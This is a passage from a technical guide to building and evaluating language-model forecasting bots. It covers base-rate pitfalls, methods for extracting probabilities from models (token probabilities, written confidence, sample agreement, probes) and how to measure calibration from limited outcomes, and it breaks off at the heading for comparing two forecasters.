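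A difference that small could easily come from something else these developers had in common. The survey compared many practices, which makes it likelier that some would look useful by chance, and it relied on developers' descriptions of their own methods. It also found that 34% of winners and no non-winners looked up similar questions that had already resolved, although among the winners, doing so made little difference to the score. Such questions are a convenient reference class, but people tend to write questions about events already in the news, so they may not represent similar events in general. In the next tournament, covered in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), the strongest predictor of performance was the use of GPT-5.4, and even that wasn't statistically significant.

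### How base rates go wrong

A language model can write "about 15% of such ballots lead to strikes" without having counted any ballots. In one of Murphy's examples, a system had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After one search, the system wrote that renaming attempts usually fail, with a "base rate <1%", and cut its forecast from 50% to 5%. The published trace lists no past renamings to support the figure. The system then found that the US president had signed an order making the change and that Google Maps had adopted the name, and it raised the forecast to 65%. It finally submitted 28%, after reasoning that the site's maps were fixed images that someone would have to redraw. The name did not appear in time, but that doesn't show that the 1% was based on real cases.

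The remedy is to ask for the cases themselves, along with how many there were, how many ended in the event, and where the list came from. Ordinary software can then do the counting. A rate that a model only recalls may still be useful, but it deserves little weight because o4-mini estimated unfamiliar statistics poorly in the OpenEstimate test.

Real counts can mislead too, if the forecaster picks the class after seeing the results. If 20 narrow classes each contain four cases and have a true rate of 20%, there is a 42% chance that at least one will show three or more events. A forecaster who already expects a strike can call that class the closest comparison and report 75%, even though every number in the argument is correct. A language model can do the same if it settles on a probability first and then looks for reasons. Listing the classes before counting and using the same rule to choose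 them for every question both help prevent this. A consistent rule also lets the developer test it on resolved questions, which isn't possible when the class is improvised for each question.

Finally, a class can go out of date. Every forecast of this kind assumes that the future will resemble the past in some relevant way, as Höltgen points out. Suppose a new law makes it easier to call a strike, and strikes have followed 9 of the 15 ballots held since. The old rate of 20% now describes a different legal system. Discarding it leaves only 15 cases, while pooling all the ballots would bury the change under 200 old ones. Shrinkage offers a compromise, with the older ballots as the broad class. If they count as 10 cases, the estimate is (9 + 2)/(15 + 10), or 44%. If they count as only 2, because the law changed so much, it is 55%. The old records can't settle which weight is right, because they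 contain no ballots held under the new law. Earlier changes in strike law might give some guidance, if there were enough of them to compare. (A later section gives the arithmetic for updating forecasts when a base rate is known to have changed.)

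## Reading a probability out of a language model

A language model can supply a probability directly, but different ways of getting it can produce very different numbers from the same model. For the strike ballot, a developer could look up how likely the model was to answer "Yes", ask it to write a percentage, ask it the question twenty times and count the answers, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity.

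| Route | Access needed | Cost per forecast | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's token probabilities | One short answer | How likely the model is to write "Yes" |
| Verbalized probability | Text only | One answer | A number that the model writes |
| Sample agreement | Text only | Five answers or more | How often the model's answers match |
| Probe | The model's internals and many resolved questions | Almost nothing extra, after training | An estimate, fitted to past outcomes, that the answer is right |

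### Token probabilities

The simplest version asks for a one-word answer and reads the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.24, "No" gets 0.56, and everything else the model might have written shares the other 0.20. Leaving out everything else gives

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 30%

The developer also has to add up variants such as "yes" and "YES". All this costs only one token of output, but it needs an interface that returns token probabilities. Most deployed models don't offer one, according to Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

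Open questions such as "Which country will win?" are harder. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens penalises long answers, and different wordings of the same answer, such as "the US" and "United States", split its probability between them. Averaging the log-probability per token removes the length penalty, but the resulting score is no longer the answer's probability.

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method called P(True). The model first proposes an answer. The developer then shows it the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The developer only has to read the probabilities for one word, however long the proposed answer is.

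Token probabilities become misleading if the model reasons first. Once its reasoning ends in "so a strike is unlikely", the next word is almost sure to be "No", whether the chance of a strike is 5% or 40%. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to forecast from news articles. (Some of them work for Eternis, which makes the model.) They read the probabilities of candidate answers to 302 questions, once without reasoning and once after it. Reasoning made the leading answer more probable on 67% of the questions. But when the model's answer without reasoning was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. So a token probability is a better measure of the model's doubt if it is read before the reasoning.

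The wording can also bias the result, as with Qwen3.8-27B's lean towards "no", so it helps to ask both "Will there be a strike?" and, in a separate call, "Will there be no strike?"

### Asking the model to write a number

To get a verbalized probability, the developer asks the model the question, tells it to end its answer with a line such as "Probability: 30%", and extracts the number. Most forecasting bots use this method because it works with any chatbot.

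The early findings were mixed. In 2023 Tian and colleagues reported that the written confidence of models trained on human feedback could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that written confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of five.

Newer models still cluster their confidence on a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for answers and confidence on school-subject, maths and common-misconception questions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and was right 85% of the time when it did. Its average calibration error was 0.08, about half of Gemini's 0.15, so the size of the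 problem varies a lot between models.

Long reasoning doesn't cure it either. In September 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses to each of a large set of maths questions from three small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers got high numbers too. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. (A later section covers such training.)

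These results concern a model's confidence in an answer it has just given, and they may not carry over to forecasts of events. A model that writes 95 after almost every quiz answer may still give a 30% chance of a strike. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, for instance, plain requests produced forecasts fairly close to 50%.

Rounding does little harm by itself. Rounding an otherwise accurate forecast to the nearest five points changes it by at most 2.5 points, which adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. Clustering does more harm because questions with very different chances get the same probability, which reduces discrimination.

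### What the written number reflects

A model might work out its confidence only when someone asks for it, or it might already have assessed its answer by then. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, by examining the model's activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute for each token of text. They asked the model trivia questions, then showed it each question with the answer it had given and asked how confident it was.

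Their experiments suggest that the model assesses its confidence in advance and stores the result. The line break right after the answer carries information about confidence, even though the request for confidence comes later in the text. When the researchers copied the activations at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the written confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. In another test, they blocked the model's attention to the question and answer while it wrote its confidence, which had no more effect than a control. Blocking attention to the line break changed the number in about 21% of cases.

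The stored assessment draws on more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in written confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Even with this extra information, the written confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average token log-probability did. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token log-probability. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

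Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, treated each set of a model's internal activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They found one direction in this space that predicted how often the model got a question right and another that predicted the confidence it wrote. In Qwen2.5-7B the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). They conclude that the model has information about its own accuracy but doesn't use it when it writes down its confidence.

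The angle alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. In a space with so many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and readings along perpendicular directions can still be correlated. A test that changed the activations gives stronger evidence. Adding the confidence direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B raised its average written confidence on maths questions from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18% on the same questions.

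A model's explanation of its forecast is not a reliable guide to the probability it gives. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from the prompts of Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than five points in 460 cases, but in 107 of these (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

### Scale, wording and timing

Dai and Wang compared whole-number scales from 0–5 to 0–100. The 0–20 scale separated right answers from wrong ones best in all seven models they tried. On their measure of efficiency, where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 on the 0–5 scale, 0.90 on 0–10, 0.95 on 0–20 and 0.92 on 0–100. The other models scored 0.05 to 0.08 higher on 0–20 than on 0–100.

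These gains are small, and they are in discrimination, not calibration. The method may also have put the coarse scales at a disadvantage, because the study split responses into high and low confidence at 90% or 95% of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, only a 10 is above either cut-off. The researchers didn't test decimals from 0 to 1.

A coarse scale can't express the low probabilities needed to forecast rare events. On a 0–20 scale, the lowest number above zero stands for 5%. A forecaster who gives 5% to each of a thousand events that have a 1% chance predicts that 50 will happen, but only about 10 will. Answering 0 instead incurs an infinite penalty under the log score whenever one of them happens. A percentage with decimals allowed is safer for rare events.

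Unusual ranges are a bad idea. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' answers bunched up near the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, about a fifth of Qwen3-30B's responses were clearly outside the range.

The wording of the request seems to matter less. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference, and reversing the labels at the ends of the scale made its estimates slightly worse. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o, in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), and found that most gave similar numbers when only the prompt's phrasing changed.

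The wording of the evidence has a larger effect. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested this in October 2026 by giving models a short scene and a statement, then adding a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For instance, if the streets are wet, news of a nearby water festival makes rain less likely. The added sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The study covered 15 setups, with models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all of them, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 setups, "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points.

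Giving hearsay somewhat less weight is reasonable, since it is weaker evidence. But in seven of the setups, hearsay also made the model more likely to move in the wrong direction, which is harder to justify. A bot that sometimes pastes in a news report and sometimes writes "a newspaper claims that" may therefore get different forecasts from the same facts.

Jhang also compared asking for one probability with asking for five, each with a weight, and using the weighted average as the forecast. For example, estimates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50% with weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 31%. Asking for five made extreme forecasts (5% or lower, or 95% or higher) less common in every setup, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. In some setups it also made the model respond less to new information, by up to 13.7 points. The scenes have no known true probabilities, so the study can't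 show whether the milder forecasts were better calibrated. The five estimates come from a single response, so they are less independent than forecasts from separate calls, which a later section covers.

A model writes from left to right, so if it gives the probability before its reasoning, the reasoning can only justify that number. Even so, reasoning first may change the number very little. Sarfati and colleagues had Eternis-Forecaster 32B state its confidence in its answers with and without its usual reasoning. The two sets of confidences ranked the questions almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), and neither was systematically higher. Reasoning improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Jhang found that reasoning first made extreme forecasts somewhat rarer in two OpenAI models and lowered the average probability by about two points.

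Miao and Ungar give a reason to have small models solve a problem and rate their confidence in separate responses. When a model only rated its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy partly agreed, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it did both in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Their models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are several generations old, so a developer using a newer model should test both arrangements.

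### Agreement among repeated samples

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and take the share of answers in the largest group. If seven out of ten responses name the Loire as the longest river in France, the confidence is 70%. This method needs only the model's text output, but ten responses take ten times as much computation as one. The estimate is also imprecise, because a model that names the Loire 70% of the time in the long run can easily name it in six or eight of ten responses.

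For questions with fixed answers, agreement between samples often works well as a probability, because mistakes tend to vary while right answers match. But it is too high when the model makes the same mistake every time. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, compared agreement across five samples with a single written confidence in Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, agreement had a calibration error of 0.017, against 0.215 for the written confidence. On GSM-Hard, a more difficult version, the errors were 0.213 and 0.595. Agreement was still better, but its error was more than ten times as large as on GSM8K.

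Some published results make agreement between samples look better than it can be in use. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, but that score comes from counting how many of the ten were correct, which requires knowing the answer.

A more basic problem with future events is that agreement measures how much the model's answer changes from one run to the next, not how likely the event is. Suppose a model puts the chance of a strike at 30%. Asked twenty times whether there will be one, it sensibly answers "no" every time, just as it would if it put the chance at 1%.

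If each run arrives at a slightly different estimate, some will go over 50% and come out as "yes". The table shows how often that happens if the estimates follow a normal curve around the model's average:

| Model's average estimate | Standard deviation of 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% "yes" | 2% | 16% |
| 45% | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 60% | 98% | 84% | 69% |

The share of "yes" answers depends as much on the variation between runs as on the model's estimate, and a developer can change that variation with the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Sarfati and colleagues put 296 forecasting questions to Eternis-Forecaster 8B ten times each at a range of temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, average agreement between runs fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and written confidence near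 50%. An event's probability does not depend on the temperature, so agreement between runs is not a direct measure of it.

Asking each run for a probability instead of a "yes" or "no" fixes this. The spread of those probabilities still doesn't measure the uncertainty about the event. If twenty runs all give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, the spread is zero even though nobody can predict the outcome.

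### Checking an answer against its rivals

Putting a claim in the prompt can raise the probability a model gives it, especially if the model has little information about the subject. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that might assign 60% to an actor having been born in 1980 and, in a separate call, 60% to the same actor having been born in 1990.

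The DINCO method corrects a model's confidence in an answer when its confidences in mutually exclusive answers add up to more than 100%. The model writes alternative answers, called distractors, and rates its confidence in each one in a separate call. The developer then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total for all the answers, including the original. Suppose a model gives three election candidates 60%, 50% and 40% when asked about each separately. The total is 150%, so the first candidate's 60% becomes 40%. If the total is below 100%, the original confidence stays as it is, because the list may have left out the true answer.

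A second, smaller model compares the meanings of the answers. It gives less weight to distractors that repeat each other or don't contradict the original claim. For example, "the incumbent wins" shouldn't count as a rival to an answer that names the incumbent. DINCO then averages the corrected confidence with sample agreement, which measures something different. The answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also the one it rated most likely to be true on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions.

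On two sets of factual questions, DINCO's calibration error was on average 0.077 and 0.092 lower than that of the best alternative. With ten calls to the model, it also beat plain agreement with 100 calls. Those questions all had fixed answers. For a future event, averaging in the agreement would bring back the problem of the unanimous "no", so it makes sense to keep only the correction for rivals.

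Asking about each candidate answer in turn also shows whether a method gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence, a fault that calibration scores can miss. Xia and colleagues simulated a method with this fault, whose confidence depended only on how easy the question was. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83. Most of the ten real methods they tested were also weak at telling different answers apart.

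### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and returns a probability. To build one, a developer runs the model on questions with known outcomes, records its activations, and notes whether each answer was right. The developer then fits a weight for each activation. In the simplest version the probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The model itself doesn't change. Once the weights are fitted, a new forecast needs only the activations from a normal run, so the extra cost is tiny. But the developer needs access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

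Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a forecasting question would turn out right. The table compares their calibration errors with those of the models' written probabilities:

| Model and questions | Written probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, sports news | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera news | 0.178 | 0.140 |
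| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

In the main test, Eternis-Forecaster 8B's answers were right 70% of the time when it wrote a probability of about 93%, and 44% of the time when it wrote about 75%. The probe had no such bias, but it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758 for the written probabilities.

The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers fitted it to past outcomes and left the written probabilities uncorrected. The two discriminate almost equally well, so relabelling the written numbers (93% becomes 70%, 75% becomes 44%) might calibrate them about as well as the probe. The study includes a fairer comparison on competition maths, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to give calibrated confidence. After correction, the model's written confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly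 better than the probe's 0.143, but the probe was still better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Probes have a clearer advantage where the written number carries almost no information. Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B, which gave close to its maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but got only 57% right. Its written confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701, and probes reached between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token used.

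A probe can also reveal influences that the written reasoning leaves out. In the 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

The result for Al Jazeera news suggests that probes fail when new questions differ from the ones used for fitting. A probe's weights are also specific to particular activations in one network, so a new model needs a new probe.

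### Choosing a route

The choice of method depends first on whether the probability should describe an event or the model's own answer, and then on what access the developer has to the model.

| Purpose | Access | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast an event | Text only | Let the model reason, then ask for a percentage for every possible outcome |
| Forecast many yes-or-no events cheaply | Token probabilities | Read "Yes" and "No" before any reasoning, with the question put both ways |
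| Judge an answer to a factual question | Text only | Agreement among five to ten samples, plus a check against rival answers if the budget allows |
| Judge an answer to a factual question | Token probabilities | P(True), divided by the total for the rival answers |
| Either, with many resolved questions | The model's internals | A probe, if it beats the written probability after both have been fitted to the same outcomes |

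A number used only to decide which questions deserve more work has to rank them well but needn't be calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues used the spread of the token probabilities before the model reasoned to choose which questions Eternis-Forecaster 32B should reason about. This saved 30% to 47% of the tokens without reducing accuracy.

If someone will read a model's number as a probability, the developer should fix the prompt, scale, temperature and model version before starting to record forecasts. Changing any of these can change what "70%" means, and earlier forecasts are then little help in judging later ones.

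## Measuring calibration from a limited number of outcomes

Once some questions have resolved, a developer can check the forecasts against the outcomes. Take an invented bot that has forecast 60 yes-or-no questions and used only six different probabilities:

| Forecast | Questions | Happened | Observed frequency | Gap (observed minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% | +10 points |
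| 20% | 10 | 1 | 10% | −10 |
| 40% | 10 | 5 | 50% | +10 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 | 40% | −20 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | −20 |

A reliability diagram plots each row as a point, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. An overconfident forecaster's points lie above it on the left, where events happen more often than forecast, and below it on the right. The bot's points roughly follow the overconfident pattern.

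The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the sizes of the gaps, weighting each group by its number of questions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average forecast in group b − observed frequency in group b|

For the bot this is (10 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 0 + 20)/6 = 11.7 points, or 0.117. (The calibration error in the Brier decomposition squares the same gaps, which gives 0.018.)

### The choice of bins

Most forecasters use too many different probabilities for each to have its own group, so people sort the forecasts into bins. The result depends on where the bins begin and end:

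| Bins | ECE of the same 60 forecasts |
|---|---|
| One for each forecast value | 0.117 |
| Three, cut at 33% and 67% | 0.050 |
| Two, cut at 50% | 0.083 |

With three bins, the first bin looks perfect because its 10% forecasts were too low and its 20% forecasts were too high by the same amount. With two bins, all the forecasts above 50% share a bin, and none of their errors cancel.

Kumar, Liang and Ma prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They also construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. When they tested an image classifier, the measured error was about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

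Kumar and colleagues had 25,000 test images, but most forecasting records have a few hundred questions, so their result may not be a reason to use as many bins as possible.

### Noise looks like miscalibration

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 100 questions, spread evenly over ten bins. Each bin holds ten questions. If the forecast in a bin is p, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/10), which is 16 points for p = 50% and 9 points for p = 90%. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard deviations, and the average of √(p(1 − p)) over the whole scale is about 0.39. The expected ECE is therefore roughly

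0.8 × 0.39 / √10 ≈ 0.10

even though the true calibration error is zero. With 1,000 questions, each bin holds 100, and the same calculation gives 0.03. In general the figure is about 0.31 × √(bins/questions), so halving it takes four times as many questions.

This affects published results too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.120 with ten bins. By the calculation above, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same number of forecasts in each bin would have scored about 0.06. Some of Claude's error is real, because only 14 of the 20 events it put above 90% happened, which luck alone would very rarely produce. But its 29 forecasts of 64% came true 72% of the time, a gap that luck could easily explain.

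Subtracting 0.06 from 0.120 would not give the true error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated forecasters whose true error they knew and found that the upward bias is largest for perfectly calibrated ones. When the real gap is large, noise is about as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) separately analyses the distortion from binning and the distortion from limited data. The two can have opposite effects, so a measured ECE may be too high or too low.

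### Allowing for the noise

A simulation can show how much the diagram would vary by luck alone if every forecast were exactly right. It draws a random outcome for each question, using the forecast probability, then recomputes the diagram, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each bin make up its consistency band. For ten questions at 90%, the band runs from 70% to 100%. All six of the invented bot's points fall inside their bands, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get an ECE of 0.117 or worse about a third of the time.

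Bootstrapping estimates how much a score might change with another set of similar questions. The developer draws 60 questions at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, recomputes the score, and does this many times. This works well for the Brier score, but it adds to the upward bias of ECE because the repeated questions make each bin even noisier.

Other methods correct the estimate. With squared gaps the correction is simple. Luck adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected squared gap of a bin with n questions, so the developer estimates that amount from the observed frequency f and subtracts it:

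corrected squared gap = gap² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that dividing by n − 1 leaves less bias than dividing by n. For the invented bot, subtracting the average correction of 0.021 from the average squared gap of 0.018 gives −0.003, so the record contains no detectable miscalibration. The bot may still be miscalibrated, since 60 questions provide little evidence. ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no similarly simple correction formula. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes how to compute the expected inflation bin by bin and subtract it.

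Roelofs and colleagues compared several estimators, all using squared gaps, so their figures aren't on the same scale as an ordinary ECE. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. The corrected version did best for well-calibrated models, and a "sweep" did best for miscalibrated ones. The sweep keeps adding bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. They also used each measure to choose a correction method for each of ten image classifiers. Ordinary binning led to the right choice for three classifiers, and the sweep for seven.

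Smoothed versions replace bins with a weighted average. To estimate the observed frequency at 70%, for example, they use all the forecasts but give the most weight to those closest to 70%. The developer has to choose how quickly the weight falls off, and this choice affects the result in much the same way as the number of bins.

*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the inflation by splitting the data. It uses one part to learn a relabelling, such as "90% becomes 70%", and the other to measure how much the relabelling improves the score. A relabelling learned from noise won't help on new questions, so this method tends to underestimate miscalibration. Splitting also leaves fewer questions for each step, which is a problem when there are only 60.

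### What ECE leaves out

ECE has no sign, so it can't tell overconfidence from underconfidence. Signed overconfidence can:

overconfidence = average confidence in the favoured answer − share of favoured answers that were right

A 10% forecast counts as 90% confidence in "no". The invented bot's average confidence was 76.7% and it was right on 41 of 60 questions (68.3%), so it was overconfident by 8.3 points. Its forecasts were also too high by 5 points, which is a separate error, since they averaged 50% and the events happened 45% of the time. A bot that forecasts 90% when it should forecast 80%, and equally often forecasts 10% when it should forecast 20%, is overconfident even though its forecasts are not too high or too low on average.

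*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports both ECE and signed overconfidence for 11 models, none newer than 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, a 9-point gap, but they were underconfident on the easier sets. Signed errors in opposite directions cancel when results are pooled, so it is worth breaking them down by difficulty.

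The signed figure can also help check the calculations. In Nel's results, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning has by far the worst ECE, 0.395, but its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%, so its signed figure is only 15 points. ECE can be larger than the signed figure without any error, but the paper's figures also conflict. GPT-5.2 is reported as right on 34% of the questions where its confidence was above 90%, and elsewhere as wrong on only 28% of them. Averaged over all the questions, the accuracies in the bins come to about 40%, which is the share of questions that resolved "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, although it must often have answered "no" to reach 65% accuracy. The most likely explanation is that it gave its confidence in its own answer, which was then scored as the probability of "yes". If so, much of the 0.395 is an artefact, and so is the evidence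 for the paper's claim that extra reasoning made calibration worse. Claude Opus 4.5 used the whole scale, so its ECE of 0.120 looks more reliable.

ECE also ignores discrimination. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, always answering 50% had a perfect ECE of 0.00, and forecaster A's constant 40% would too. The Brier decomposition shows both calibration and discrimination, so it is better for judging whether forecasts are useful. With few questions, noise in the observed frequencies inflates both the calibration error and the discrimination, and *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* warns that the sizes of the parts are often hard to interpret.

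Errors in different groups of questions can cancel too, as with B's winter and summer days. (A later section covers checks by group.)

Forecasts of rare events should be judged by the log score, because ECE and the Brier score barely reflect large relative errors in small probabilities. Suppose a bot gives a 0.1% chance to each of 1,000 disasters whose true chance is 1%. Its forecasts imply about one disaster, and about ten happen, but its ECE is only 0.009. Its expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than that of a 1% forecast, while its expected log score is 25% worse. Even the log score can't reveal the error if the record is too short to include any disasters.

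### Several options and numeric answers

Multiple-choice forecasts can be calibrated in two senses, which Kumar and colleagues call top-label and marginal calibration. Top-label calibration concerns only the option given the highest probability, while marginal calibration checks every option separately. Suppose a bot gives the home team 60%, a draw 30% and the away team 10% in each of 100 matches, and there are 60 home wins, 20 draws and 20 away wins. The bot has perfect top-label calibration, but it overestimated draws and underestimated away wins. Top-label calibration is enough for someone who only acts on the favourite. Anyone who bets on outsiders, or has to rule out an unlikely but dangerous diagnosis, needs marginal calibration. Checking three options in 100 matches doesn't give 300 independent observations, because only one result can happen in each match.

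For numeric forecasts, the simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that land inside a stated interval. In the earlier measles forecast, the 10th percentile was 40 cases and the 90th was 160. Across many forecasts, 80% of outcomes should fall inside intervals like this one. Lower coverage means the intervals are too narrow, which is overconfidence. But with only 50 questions, a calibrated forecaster's coverage could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 90% by chance.

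Michael and colleagues avoided this noise by asking models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and to say how likely the guess was to be correct to within a certain number of years. They could then calculate the true probability from US life tables instead of waiting for outcomes. For the narrowest range, one year either side of the guess, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%.

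Coverage can be right even when the forecasts are wrong, for example if every miss is above the interval. To check for this, the developer can record the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell, and plot these percentiles in a histogram. With linear interpolation between the stated percentiles, an outcome of 100 measles cases would fall at the 60th. If the forecasts are calibrated, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the histogram is flat. A U shape means that the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide. If most outcomes fall at high percentiles, the forecasts were too low. With 50 questions and ten bars, the average bar has five outcomes, and a bar with two or eight is not unusual even if the forecasts are calibrated.

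### The Brier Index

Brier scores are awkward to explain, since they are squared probabilities and lower is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose a rescaled version, which ForecastBench has adopted as its main measure:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On this index, a forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100, one who always answers 50% scores 50, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 0. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench, which is about 70.6 on the index. Someone who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't would get the same score.

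The index is different from the percentage of correct forecasts. A forecaster who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but have an index of 51. Like the Brier score, the index can't be compared across different sets of questions.

The index isn't a proper scoring rule either, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in March 2026 after readers pointed it out. With a single question, it depends only on the absolute error, which rewards exaggerated probabilities. This incentive shrinks quickly as questions are added and is already small with ten independent ones. Taking the square root after averaging the Brier scores doesn't change the ranking of forecasters, but Murphy points out that averaging the indexes of two sets of questions can. Suppose X has Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.18 on the two sets, and Y has 0.09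 on both. Y has the better average Brier score (0.090 against 0.095), but X has the better average index (73.8 against 70).

### Questions that share a cause

All the calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. Suppose a bot gives a party a 70% chance of winning each of ten seats, and one national swing decides them all. The observed frequency will be 0% or 100%, and either way the ten outcomes amount to a test of only one forecast.

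If questions come in clusters of m and any two in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A hundred questions in clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 18.

The 400 items in Murphy's backtest contain 355 distinct questions, some asked on two dates, but they produced 791 outcomes because many resolved at several horizons. Each of the two batches includes 20 questions on whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date than on the day of the forecast. The stations' temperatures have an average correlation of 0.93. The forecast errors are probably less correlated, because much of the 0.93 must come from the seasons, which any sensible forecaster allows for. If the errors were correlated as strongly as the temperatures, the 20 questions would provide barely more information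 than one. Even with weaker correlation, a warm week across France would affect most of the answers at once.

The remedy is to resample whole clusters. If the bootstrap draws one question about an election, it should also draw all the others about that election. Murphy does this for some comparisons, keeping all the horizons of a question together. But when he compares his system with outside ones, he resamples single outcomes, which probably makes those intervals too narrow.

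### Comparing two forecasters

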